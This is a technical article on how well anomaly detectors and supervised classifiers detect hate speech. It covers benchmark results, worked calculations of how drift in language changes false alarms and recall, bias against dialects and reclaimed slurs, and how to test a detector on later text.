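With an AUROC of 0.70, a hateful post outscores a harmless one in 70% of random pairs. Estimating the number of alerts from this requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.70 means that the two averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart.

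In a set of 1,000 comments, 50 of them hateful, a threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate makes the detector flag 95 harmless comments and about 15 hateful ones. About one alert in seven is correct, and about 35 hateful comments get through. Flagging comments at random at the same rate would catch 5 hateful ones, so the detector is three times as good as chance. It could help a moderator decide what to read first, but it is far too weak to remove comments automatically.

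Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. To catch 95% of the hateful comments, the detector would have to flag about 82% of the harmless ones (776 out of 950), which would save the moderator little reading.

### Larger comparisons

Stormfront is only one forum, but Xu, Gábor and colleagues (2023) ran 22 algorithms on 17 text collections in *Comparative Analysis of Anomaly Detection Algorithms in Text Data*. Seven collections, including the Stormfront set, contain hateful or offensive posts, in English, Chinese and French. The others cover news topics and opinions, mostly product and film reviews. The researchers sampled each collection so that 10% of its texts were anomalies, and turned the texts into weighted word counts or embeddings.

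The median AUROC was 0.474 on the hate speech collections, slightly worse than chance, and 0.768 on the news topics. Xu and colleagues caution that the news texts are tidy and the hate speech comes largely from social media, so misspellings and other noise may explain some of the gap.

They also grouped the algorithms by how much they learn from labels:

| What the algorithm learns from | Number of algorithms | Mean AUROC, all 17 collections |
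|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled texts, anomalies included | 16 | 0.539 |
| Normal texts only | 2 | 0.581 |
| Some labelled anomalies as well | 4 | 0.721 |

These means include news and reviews, so 0.721 is not an estimate for hate speech. The four algorithms in the last row also learn from examples of what they are meant to detect, which makes them closer to supervised classifiers than to anomaly detectors. Their lead suggests that even a few labels help, which weakens the argument that anomaly detection saves labelling work.

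Xu and colleagues left every algorithm at its default settings, because choosing settings by their AUROC would indirectly use the labels. This may be one reason their results are lower than those of Barrett and colleagues. They split the texts at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, so old and new texts could appear in both the training and test data.

Even with newer embeddings, anomaly detectors do much worse on hate speech than on spam. Cao and colleagues combined eight anomaly detectors with eight embedding models, three of them from OpenAI. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.96 on email spam, 0.64 on hate speech, and 0.56 on a set of offensive tweets. The offensive set contains only 21 anomalies, so the standard error of the 0.56 is about 0.07 and the result could easily be due to chance.

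Plots of the embeddings suggest why. Spam messages form compact clusters away from normal messages, while hateful and offensive posts lie scattered among the normal ones. Some combinations even reversed the ranking. One detector had an AUROC of only 0.30 on hate speech, which means it rated the hateful tweet as more typical than the harmless one in 70% of pairs. Perhaps the hateful tweets repeat a few slurs and stock phrases while the harmless ones cover many topics, but the AUROC alone cannot confirm this. Cao and colleagues did not take the dates of the texts into account.

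*Text-ADBench* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that the performance of different methods across data sets follows a few common patterns, so past results can predict how well a method will do on a new data set. A newspaper could try a handful of methods on its own comments and estimate how well the others would do without running them.

All these comparisons obtain their anomalies by taking a labelled collection and discarding most of one class until it is rare. Cao and colleagues, for instance, reduced the hateful posts to about 3%. Bejan and colleagues criticise this practice because methods tuned on such data may detect only particular kinds of anomaly. Discarding posts this way also makes hate speech rare in the test, whether or not it is rare in the community the posts came from.

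### Training on hateful text instead

Bose and Su (2022), in *Deep One-Class Hate Speech Detection Model*, argue that hate speech is the coherent class and that everything else is too varied to model, since "not hateful" covers insults, jokes and recipes. Their one-class support vector machine therefore draws its boundary around hateful posts and treats everything outside it as not hateful. This is the opposite of an anomaly detector as defined here, because the stored model describes hate speech.

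The method is also less of a one-class method than its name suggests. A neural network first turns each post into a list of features for the support vector machine, and that network learns from labelled posts of both classes. The best results also required some non-hateful posts in the support vector machine's training data. On Stormfront, F1 was 0.88 when 5% of those training posts were not hateful, but at most 0.72 when all of them were hateful.

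Bose and Su tested on balanced data, half hateful and half not. On such data, a program that flags every post has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Training on hateful posts alone did only slightly better than this on two datasets and much worse on a third. Its best F1 was 0.70 on the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, 0.69 on a set of tweets about immigrants and women, and 0.46 on a mixture of Facebook and Twitter posts.

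With the 5% of harmless posts included, the method scored two or three points higher than an ordinary two-class version of the same network on four of the five data sets, and two points lower on the fifth. This small gain came from a model that used labels for both classes. Bose and Su give their split as 80:20:20, which adds up to 120%, and don't mention ordering the posts by time.

The design is still interesting for anyone worried about drift, because it fails in different places:

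| Change | Model of normal text | Model of hateful text |
|---|---|---|
| Readers begin to discuss masks | The new comments score high, so false alarms rise | The new comments lie outside the boundary, so the model leaves them alone |
| Abusers invent new slurs | The new slurs score high, so the detector may catch them | The new slurs lie outside the boundary, so recall falls |
| The platform permits an insult it used to remove | Comments with the insult become false alarms if they score high | Comments with the insult become false alarms if they lie inside the boundary |

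These are only tendencies. In Bose and Su's version, the network that computes the features was not trained on any comments about masks, so it could place one on either side of the boundary.

An operator can also model both kinds of text. Serrà, Leontiadis and colleagues (2017), in *Class-based Prediction Errors to Detect Hate Speech with Out-of-vocabulary Words*, train one language model for each class to predict the next character of a text. A neural network then classifies each new tweet using all the models' prediction errors on it. The system is a supervised classifier, but its inputs are the kind of prediction errors that an anomaly detector measures.

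The second language model supplies the missing term $\log p^-(x)$. Suppose that a new word such as *Maskenpflicht* adds 14 to the surprise under both the model of normal text and the model of abusive text. The difference is zero, so the word does not affect whether the comment looks abusive. A misspelt slur might add 14 under the first model but only 9 under the second, because the abusive examples contain similar strings of characters. The difference of 5 then points to abuse, even though neither model has seen the exact spelling. The neural network can learn to subtract the errors in this way, but it does not have to.

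Serrà and colleagues tested their method on abusive tweets, splitting the data so that the test set contained words missing from the training set. In what they call preliminary studies, it outperformed competing classifiers by 4 to 11%. Splitting by vocabulary imitates the arrival of new words over time, but not other changes, such as old words taking on new meanings.

### Typical prompts and typical comments

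Ganguly and colleagues have published the strongest results for an anomaly detector on hateful text. Their system, T3, screens the prompts people send to a chatbot and can also check the chatbot's answers. On a poster for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they describe the approach as asking whether a prompt still looks like typical safe usage.

T3 stores about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions for chatbots. It computes three embeddings for each new prompt and compares their positions with those of the stored prompts. For each embedding it records four things:

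1. whether the new prompt falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe prompt, where a neighbourhood is a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest safe prompt;
2. how many such neighbourhoods contain it;
3. what share of the safe prompts fall inside the new prompt's own neighbourhood, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test;
4. whether any safe prompt falls inside that neighbourhood at all.

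This gives twelve numbers per prompt. A density estimate or a one-class support vector machine, fitted to the numbers for safe prompts, turns each prompt's numbers into an anomaly score. The table compares the support vector machine version with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, on six collections of hateful or toxic text.

| Collection | AUROC of T3 | False alarm rate of T3 at 95% recall | False alarm rate of Perspective API at 95% recall |
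|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| HatEval | 0.990 | 4.1% | 40.7% |
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| HASOC | 0.963 | 18.6% | 40.6% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968 | 16.7% | 51.1% |

These figures seem to contradict everything above. Cao and colleagues took their hate speech from the Davidson collection, and no combination scored above 0.64 there.

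The difference probably comes mostly from the normal texts. Cao and colleagues compared hateful tweets with harmless tweets from the same collection. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from each collection and the safe ones from their held-out chatbot instructions. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would do very well on this test, but it would also flag a harmless tweet about football. The results may be relevant to a chatbot whose users should be sending instructions, but they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a comment section, where hateful and harmless comments come from the same readers and respond to the same articles.

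Two other tests by Ganguly and colleagues support this reading. The first used pairs of chatbot answers that people had marked as better or worse. The better answers served as the safe set, but they also contained profanity, and the two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that such methods work only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions. The second test, OR-Bench, contains harmless prompts that look risky. T3's false alarm rate on it was 22% to 25% at 95% recall, depending on the version of T3.

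None of these tests separates earlier from later texts. T3 could also do badly on a sudden new topic, because a new prompt's own neighbourhood depends on the other prompts under test. If a thousand similar questions about masks arrive in one batch, each has close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is small and contains few or no safe prompts from the store. The questions would then look more unusual on those two measures because so many people were asking them.

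A newspaper can run a fairer test on its own comments. The test needs harmless and hateful comments from the same few weeks and, if possible, from under the same articles, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising the source or the topic. The baseline should come from the same period but must not include the test comments. With 100 hateful and 1,000 harmless comments, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is precise enough to distinguish a weak detector from chance. If the result is close to 0.5, a more recent baseline will not help, and the newspaper would do better to spend its money on labels for a supervised classifier.

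## Calculate what a change in normal speech does to the alerts

The operator of a hate speech detector can calculate how drift would affect it before any drift happens. The calculation requires the distribution of scores for hateful posts and for harmless ones, the threshold, and the prevalence of hateful posts. The figures in the following example are invented.

Of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 (1%) are hateful. The anomaly scores of normal posts follow $N(0,1)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of hateful posts follow $N(3,1)$, the same curve moved up by 3. The threshold is 2.326, which 1% of normal posts exceed. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then a group of posts with mean $m$ has a share of $1-\Phi(t-m)$ above the threshold $t$:

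$$\text{false alarms} = 990{,}000 \times (1-\Phi(2.326)) \approx 9{,}900$$

$$\text{hits} = 10{,}000 \times (1-\Phi(2.326-3)) \approx 7{,}500$$

Hits are hateful posts that the detector flags. It flags 75% of all hateful posts, which is its recall. Of its 17,400 alerts, 7,500 are correct, so its precision is 43%. Each row of the table starts from these settings and changes only what is listed in its first column.

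| Change | False alarms | Hits | All alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 7,500 | 17,400 | 75% | 43% |
| Case 1: mean of normal posts rises to 0.5 | 33,600 | 7,500 | 41,100 | 75% | 18% |
| Case 1: mean of normal posts rises to 1.0 | 91,500 | 7,500 | 99,000 | 75% | 7.6% |
| The same, with the threshold raised to 3.326 | 9,900 | 3,700 | 13,600 | 37% | 27% |
| Case 2: mean of hateful posts falls to 2 | 9,900 | 3,700 | 13,600 | 37% | 27% |
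| Case 3: prevalence rises to 2% | 9,800 | 15,000 | 24,800 | 75% | 60% |

The prevalence of 1% is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every language and country they sampled.

The table describes a very good detector, because it relies on much too optimistic assumptions about the scores. A gap of three standard deviations between the two means gives an AUROC of 0.98. The factorisation models of Barrett and colleagues reached about 0.70 on Stormfront, which corresponds to a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. With that gap and the same threshold, the detector would catch about 560 of the 10,000 hateful posts, and only 5% of its alerts would be correct, even before any drift.

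### Case 1: normal speech moves away from the baseline

If people take up a new topic and every normal post scores 0.5 higher, false alarms more than triple. If scores rise by 1.0, a full standard deviation, there are nine times as many false alarms. The increase is steep because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where a small shift carries many posts across it. A stricter threshold makes the relative increase larger. At a threshold of 3.090, which only 0.1% of normal posts exceed before the shift, a rise of 1.0 multiplies false alarms by 18.

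Recall stays at 75% because the hateful posts haven't changed, but moderators now have to find the 7,500 hateful posts among 99,000 alerts. At ten seconds per alert, their reading time rises from 48 hours to 275. The same change lowers AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.92.

The operator can restore the 1% false alarm rate by raising the threshold to 3.326. That removes about 81,600 false alarms, but about 3,800 hateful posts that the detector used to flag now get through.

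This loss assumes that the hateful posts' scores stay the same. If abusers take up the new topic too, their mean may also rise by 1, to 4. Raising the threshold to 3.326 then restores every figure in the first row. A higher threshold can undo a shift that affects both kinds of post equally, but it cannot widen a gap between them that has narrowed. The operator needs recent posts labelled by people to tell which has happened.

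### Case 2: hateful speech comes to resemble normal speech

In Case 2, normal speech stays the same but abusers change how they write, for example by dropping slurs and using ordinary words. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and one of the three models whose verdicts the paper prints let it through. An anomaly detector that scores words would also let it through, because none of its words are rare.

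When the mean score of hateful posts falls from 3 to 2, recall drops from 75% to 37%. The result is the same as in the row above because in both rows the means are two standard deviations apart and the threshold sends 1% of normal posts to the moderators.

The number of alerts falls by about a fifth, which moderators could easily mistake for a decline in hate speech. If abusers kept their old style but wrote 4,900 hateful posts instead of 10,000, the detector would also produce about 13,600 alerts, with a precision of about 27%. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to read posts that the detector did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain about 64 hateful ones if abusers had changed their style, and about 12 if they had just written less.

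### Case 3: hate speech becomes more common

Precision rises from 43% to 60% when the prevalence doubles, although the detector works exactly as it did before. Written as odds, the relation is simple:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

The last fraction is 75 in both situations. The odds that an alert is correct rise from 75/99, or 0.76, to 150/98, or 1.53. A manager who tracks only precision would report an improvement in a month when missed hateful posts doubled from 2,500 to 5,000. Precision would also differ between countries. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of tweets from Kenya were hateful, so the same detector would have a precision of 56% in India and 13% in Kenya.

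*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to this calculation, although it tested general-purpose AI models that follow written rules, not anomaly detectors. The models judged posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe, and "unsafe" included pornography and violence as well as hate. One model, Gemma 4, had a precision of 0.42 on 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, and 0.87 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, of which 83.7% were unsafe.

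Prevalence accounts for that difference, but it also hides a large difference in how often Gemma 4 flagged safe posts. The precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report imply that it flagged about 2.6% of the safe posts in the random set and about three quarters of those in the other set, where its precision was twice as high. Bluesky's own system had flagged the safe posts in that second set by mistake, so they were presumably hard to judge.

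F1 also depends on prevalence, which affects a finding about language change. *Hatevolution* tested 20 language models and moderation services on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most of them, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on the others, which the paper attributes to reliance on older associations between words. But the share of hateful posts also fell. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year and seems to have labelled everything as non-hateful. If so, its F1 on non-hateful posts is $2q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the share of non-hateful posts. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 then imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

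We can use those shares to calculate the recall of mT0-large, the model the paper uses to illustrate the trend. Its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but in both years it caught about 49% of them and wrongly flagged about 44% of the others. This model's apparent decline is therefore Case 3 in reverse.

### How a supervised classifier fails on the same posts

Unlike an anomaly detector, a supervised classifier can ignore new words. An invented classifier starts every post at −3, adds 4 for a slur it learned from labelled examples, and converts the total into a probability. A post with that slur totals 1, or a 73% probability of being hateful. If the abuser switches to a slur coined last week, the classifier has no weight for it, so the total stays at −3 and the probability is under 5%. A harmless question about *Maskenpflicht* also totals −3. The toy anomaly detector from the first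 section would give both new words a higher score.

New vocabulary thus tends to put an anomaly detector in Case 1 and a classifier in Case 2. An operator will notice the extra false alarms within days because the alerts pile up, but a classifier can miss a new slur for months while only the people attacked with it complain.

Most modern classifiers split unknown words into pieces, and the pieces can push the score either way. In a second experiment, *Hatevolution* replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. Six of the 20 systems changed their classification of more than 10% of the sentences, including FLAN-T5-large, which changed 16%. Perspective API, a commercial service, changed only 3%. A changed classification can be a new miss or a new false alarm, so we can't conclude from these figures that classifiers mostly miss new terms.

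Classifiers also raise false alarms over familiar words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hate, and missed hate expressed in coded language. Tonneau and colleagues tested public classifiers. Of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms were tweets quoting someone else's hate speech.

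### What the example leaves out

In the example, drift moves the whole curve without changing its shape. Suppose instead that the mean score of normal posts stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2 because people write about a wider range of things. False alarms would rise from 9,900 to about 26,000, and an operator who watches only the average score would see no change.

Drift may also affect only some posts. If 5% of normal posts turn to a new topic and their mean jumps to 3, the average over all normal posts rises by just 0.15. This produces about 46,500 false alarms, compared with about 14,600 if every post had shifted by 0.15. Most of the 46,500 affect the people who write about the new topic.

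### Who gets the false alarms

The same concentration of false alarms can occur without any change over time. Suppose that 5% of the normal posts come from people whose dialect is underrepresented in the baseline, so their normal posts have a mean score of 1 while everyone else's have a mean of 0. The detector flags 9.2% of this group's normal posts and 1% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is only 1.4%, but the group receives 33% of the false alarms while writing 5% of the normal posts. If the operator raises the threshold to 2.47 to bring the overall rate back to 1%, the group's rate is still about 7%, and its share of the false alarms rises slightly, to over 35%.

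The toy detector from the first section shows how such a gap arises. Suppose a group contributes 2% of the words in the baseline, and one in 1,000 of its words is a term nobody else uses. That term makes up one in 50,000 words of the baseline, so it scores 10.8, while a word that everyone uses once in 1,000 words scores 6.9. A ten-word comment with three such group terms and seven words that score 6.9 averages 8.08, just above the threshold of 8. If the group contributed 4% of the baseline, the same comment would score 7.9 and pass.

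Language models show the same tendency on real text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) paired 17,479 tweets in African American English with standard English versions of the same content, and measured the perplexity of both versions under six language models on a test set of these pairs. The logarithm of perplexity is the language-model surprise described earlier. For Phi-4, perplexity was 123.9 in African American English and 26.7 in standard English. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 67.7 and 15.5. Depending on the model, the dialect raises surprise by 0.9 to 1.6 per word or word piece. An AI translator wrote the standard versions, and its smooth prose may account for part of the gap. The study did not test hate speech detection, but a detector that used this surprise as its anomaly score would be biased against the dialect from the start.

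Direct evidence on anomaly detectors comes from other kinds of data. *FairOD* (2020) varied the relative size of two groups and found that detectors flagged the smaller group more as the difference in size grew. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports a similar effect in pictures of faces. African Americans appeared in less than 15% of the pictures but in many of the outliers, and the paper conjectures that the neural network used its limited capacity on features of the larger groups.

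For text, the measurements are of supervised classifiers and prompted language models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared texts in the two varieties of English and found that the widely used classifier toxic-bert rated those in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as the others on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". *SLAyiNG* (2025), which collects queer slang, tested two classifiers on only harmless examples. One flagged 8% of them and the other 31%.

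A classifier can learn this bias from its labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. It also cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic. An anomaly detector trained without labels can't learn the bias this way, but its baseline can produce the same result.

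Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case, because the community a slur targets also uses it with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the targeted communities had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. WildGuard, a system built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory posts, so it was in effect detecting the slur. Across all systems, agreement with the annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak, and it was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

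Chance and Chang also told another system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language is allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower scores overall and warn that the system could miss more abuse. Lowering the scores has a similar effect to raising the threshold in Case 1.

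In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four recent language models sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The full test suite had shown differences between groups in the rate of false alarms, but these came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups, and they largely vanished on the matched sentences. These models apparently have less trouble with the mere mention of a group than the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, but they still misjudge how its members talk. Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

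An anomaly detector would probably give a reclaimed slur a low score if the baseline contained many friendly uses of it. It would then also give a low score to an outsider's use of the word as an insult, unless the rest of the post raised the score. It is also not always clear which posts are harmless. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the affected communities to judge the posts that Chance and Chang later used. Agreement among these members was only 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

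Harmless posts are easier to identify in dialect and ordinary slang, so an operator can measure the gap there without reading many posts. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate should flag about two of 200 harmless posts by members of one group. If it flags 18, the group is in the same position as the 5% in the example.

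## Test the detector on later text

The calculations for Cases 1 to 3 require a guess about how far the scores will move, which a test on later text replaces with a measurement. The operator picks a past date, trains the detector on the text available by then, and counts its errors on text written afterwards. Most published tests of this kind used supervised classifiers or prompted language models, not anomaly detectors.

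### The procedure

In a time-ordered split, every training text is older than every test text. The newspaper could run such a test in five steps:

1. Sort the labelled comments by date and choose a cut-off, such as 1 November 2019.
2. Train the detector on comments from before the cut-off. Everything else that it stores, including the word list, the embedding model and the threshold, must also date from before then.
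3. Run the detector on the later comments, month by month, without updating it.
4. Train a second copy on the same number of comments from the test months, leaving out the comments used for testing, and run it on the same test comments.
5. For each month, record the recall and false alarm rate of both copies, and the number of hateful comments.

The second copy is needed because the comments from April 2020 may be harder to judge than those from 2019. If both copies do badly on the April comments, the comments are hard, but if only the older copy does, its training data are out of date.

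Researchers more often shuffle all the texts and set some aside for testing. Suppose the data cover $T$ months with equal numbers of comments, and write $p_t$ for the distribution in month $t$. After shuffling, the training and test texts both come from the same mixture:

$$p_{\text{train}} = p_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

A random split therefore makes the stationarity assumption true by construction, however the language changed in those months. If 80% of the comments go into training, the detector trains on about four fifths of the comments from April 2020 and is tested on the rest. The training data then already includes many uses of *Maskenpflicht*. It may also include other replies from the same threads as the test comments, which makes the test easier still.

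Testing month by month takes a lot of labels. To measure a recall of 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 290 hateful texts per month. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, had 1,941 labelled posts for each of ten months from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, but only about 8.6% of them were hateful, or roughly 167 a month. After he divided these between training and testing, the results were too unstable to use.

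### Old and recent training data on the same comments

The German newspaper had more data. Its readers submitted 256,173 comments between November 2018 and June 2020, and its moderators rejected 16,850 of them, or about 840 a month. Justen and colleagues used these comments for a test very close to the procedure above. They trained one supervised classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number from all 20 months. They then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which were in either training set.

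The classifiers used weighted counts of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs. A program searched 15 types of classifier and combined the best ones, so the results don't depend on one poor choice of method.

Over the whole test period, F1 was 0.632 with training data from all 20 months and 0.590 with the older data. The monthly figures show where the difference arose. The recall in the table is probably an average over the two classes, like F1, so it combines the share of rejected comments the classifier flagged with the share of accepted comments it did not flag.

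| Test month | F1, all 20 months | F1, first year only | Average recall, all 20 months | Average recall, first year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.653 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.655 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.651 | 0.622 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.677 | 0.603 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.603 |
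| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.665 | 0.613 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.666 | 0.605 |

The gap in F1 averages 0.04 from November to February and 0.10 from March to June. Justen and colleagues attribute the older classifier's sharp drop to pandemic vocabulary, which is plausible given the timing.

Comparing one classifier's scores across months is riskier than comparing the two classifiers within a month. Justen and colleagues discarded accepted comments at random to make the two classes equal in size, but they did this for the dataset as a whole, not for each month. Both classifiers' June scores are consistent with a split of about 27% to 73% between the classes in that month's test comments. This split affects F1 but not average recall. Between November and June, the F1 of the classifier with the more recent data fell by 0.12, but its average recall fell by only 0.03. The class mix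 therefore probably explains most of the apparent decline.

The pandemic effect is smaller after this correction, but it remains. The gap in average recall between the two classifiers grew from about 0.03 before March to about 0.06 afterwards, so old training data lowered average recall roughly twice as much during the pandemic as before it.

Training on older comments may hurt performance more than this comparison shows, because only 32.7% of the "all 20 months" training set came from the test period. A classifier trained entirely on recent comments might have done better still.

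The balanced classes also make the classifiers look more useful than they would be in the comment section. Suppose a classifier catches 65% of the comments that moderators would reject and wrongly flags 35% of the others, which are typical rates in the table. In the full dataset, moderators rejected 6.6% of comments. At that rate, only about 12% of the classifier's alerts would be correct.

### Forward and backward in time

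In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block was later than the training block, and by little or nothing when it was earlier. They suggest this is because people keep mentioning old news. Training data from 2020 may still include comments about a politician who was in the news in 2018, but training data from 2018 includes none about the lockdown.

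The asymmetry also has a more mundane explanation. The last block runs from March to June 2020, so it includes both the pandemic and June's odd class mix. No later block exists to train on, so this difficult block is tested only in forward prediction and can lower only those scores.

Röttger's work nevertheless suggests that the asymmetry is real. After giving up on Gab, he collected Reddit comments from 36 months and trained classifiers to recognise which of five political forums a comment came from. He started from BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to new tasks with labelled examples. The classifiers again did better on past months than on future ones. This time the class mix could not have been the reason, because every month had equal numbers of comments from each forum.

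Röttger also measured how quickly a month's data become less useful. On comments from the month it was trained on, a classifier scored 5.1% higher than one trained on the same number of comments from all 36 months. On comments from the following month, it scored only 1.1% higher. After that, it usually did worse than the classifier trained on all months. These classifiers identified political forums rather than hate speech, but both tasks depend on topics that come and go.

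An operator who has labels only for recent comments may train on those and test on older ones. If a detector classifies text from before its training period better than text from after it, this test will overstate how well the detector will work on later comments.

### Five datasets in four languages

The results so far come from one newspaper and one website. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and chronological splits on five datasets. The table gives the results of the paper's best supervised classifier on each dataset, a version of BERT or its successor RoBERTa. F1 is averaged over both classes, and recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier caught.

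| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, chronological split | Recall on abuse, random split | Recall on abuse, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.88 | 0.75 | 84% | 40% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.92 | 0.91 | 84% | 77% |
| Chinese comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 | 64% | 75% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 | 55% | 42% |
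| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 | 50% | 31% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that performance drops more when a dataset covers a longer period, except for the Chinese comments. But the Chinese comments cover eight years, by far the longest period of the five datasets, so only the other four support the conclusion. How people collected the texts seems to matter at least as much as the length of the period.

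The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination". One search term for the first English dataset was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and tweets about its contestants make up most of the abuse in the later test set. The contestants' names hardly appeared in the training data. The classifier missed a tweet calling a contestant named Kat a horrible person, and another from someone who wanted to slap her face with a spatula. The annotators knew the show and counted such attacks as sexist.

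Recall on abuse fell by 44 percentage points, and the false alarm rate fell from about 8% to 3%. This looks like how a supervised classifier would be expected to fail when new words appear. The Spanish results show the same pattern on a smaller scale, although the average F1 barely changed.

Jin and colleagues also removed topic-specific words, such as the names of contestants, from the first English dataset. The difference in F1 between the two splits shrank from 0.13 to 0.10, mainly because F1 on the random split fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

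One weakness of the comparison is that the random and chronological splits use different test texts, so one set could be harder than the other. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model that they prompted but did not train on these datasets. On the first English dataset, its F1 was 0.07 higher on the later tweets than on the random selection, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swear words (8.4% against 5.6%). The later tweets were evidently not harder for every model, which makes it more likely that the trained classifier failed because its training data was old.

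The other weakness is that the chronological split is not strictly time-ordered. Jin and colleagues sorted abusive and harmless texts separately, then trained on the oldest 70% of each and tested on the newest 15%. This has the advantage of keeping the prevalence of abuse the same in training and testing. But if most of the abuse came late in the period, some abusive training texts could be newer than some harmless test texts.

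### When the share of hate speech changes too

Without that precaution, a change in prevalence can look like a decline in the classifier. For a classifier with recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, at a prevalence of $\pi$, the F1 on hateful texts is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + \pi + (1-\pi) f}$$

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied the classifiers behind Contro l'odio, a website that monitors hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They trained two supervised classifiers, an ordinary two-class support vector machine and AlBERTo, a version of BERT trained on Italian tweets, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested both on samples of about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the share of hateful tweets.

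| | AlBERTo, September | AlBERTo, February | Support vector machine, September | Support vector machine, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful tweets | 0.557 | 0.330 | 0.540 | 0.256 |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 | 0.490 | 0.157 |
| Recall | 54% | 71% | 60% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 24% | 30% | 35% |

Over six monthly samples, F1 fell by 0.227 for AlBERTo and by 0.284 for the support vector machine. Justen and colleagues cite these losses as large enough to severely limit the classifiers' practical use. But the share of hateful tweets also fell over those months, from 32.5% to 8.6%. With September's recall and false alarm rate and February's prevalence, the formula gives an F1 of 0.32 for AlBERTo and 0.25 for the support vector machine, so the change in prevalence alone is enough to account for almost the entire loss.

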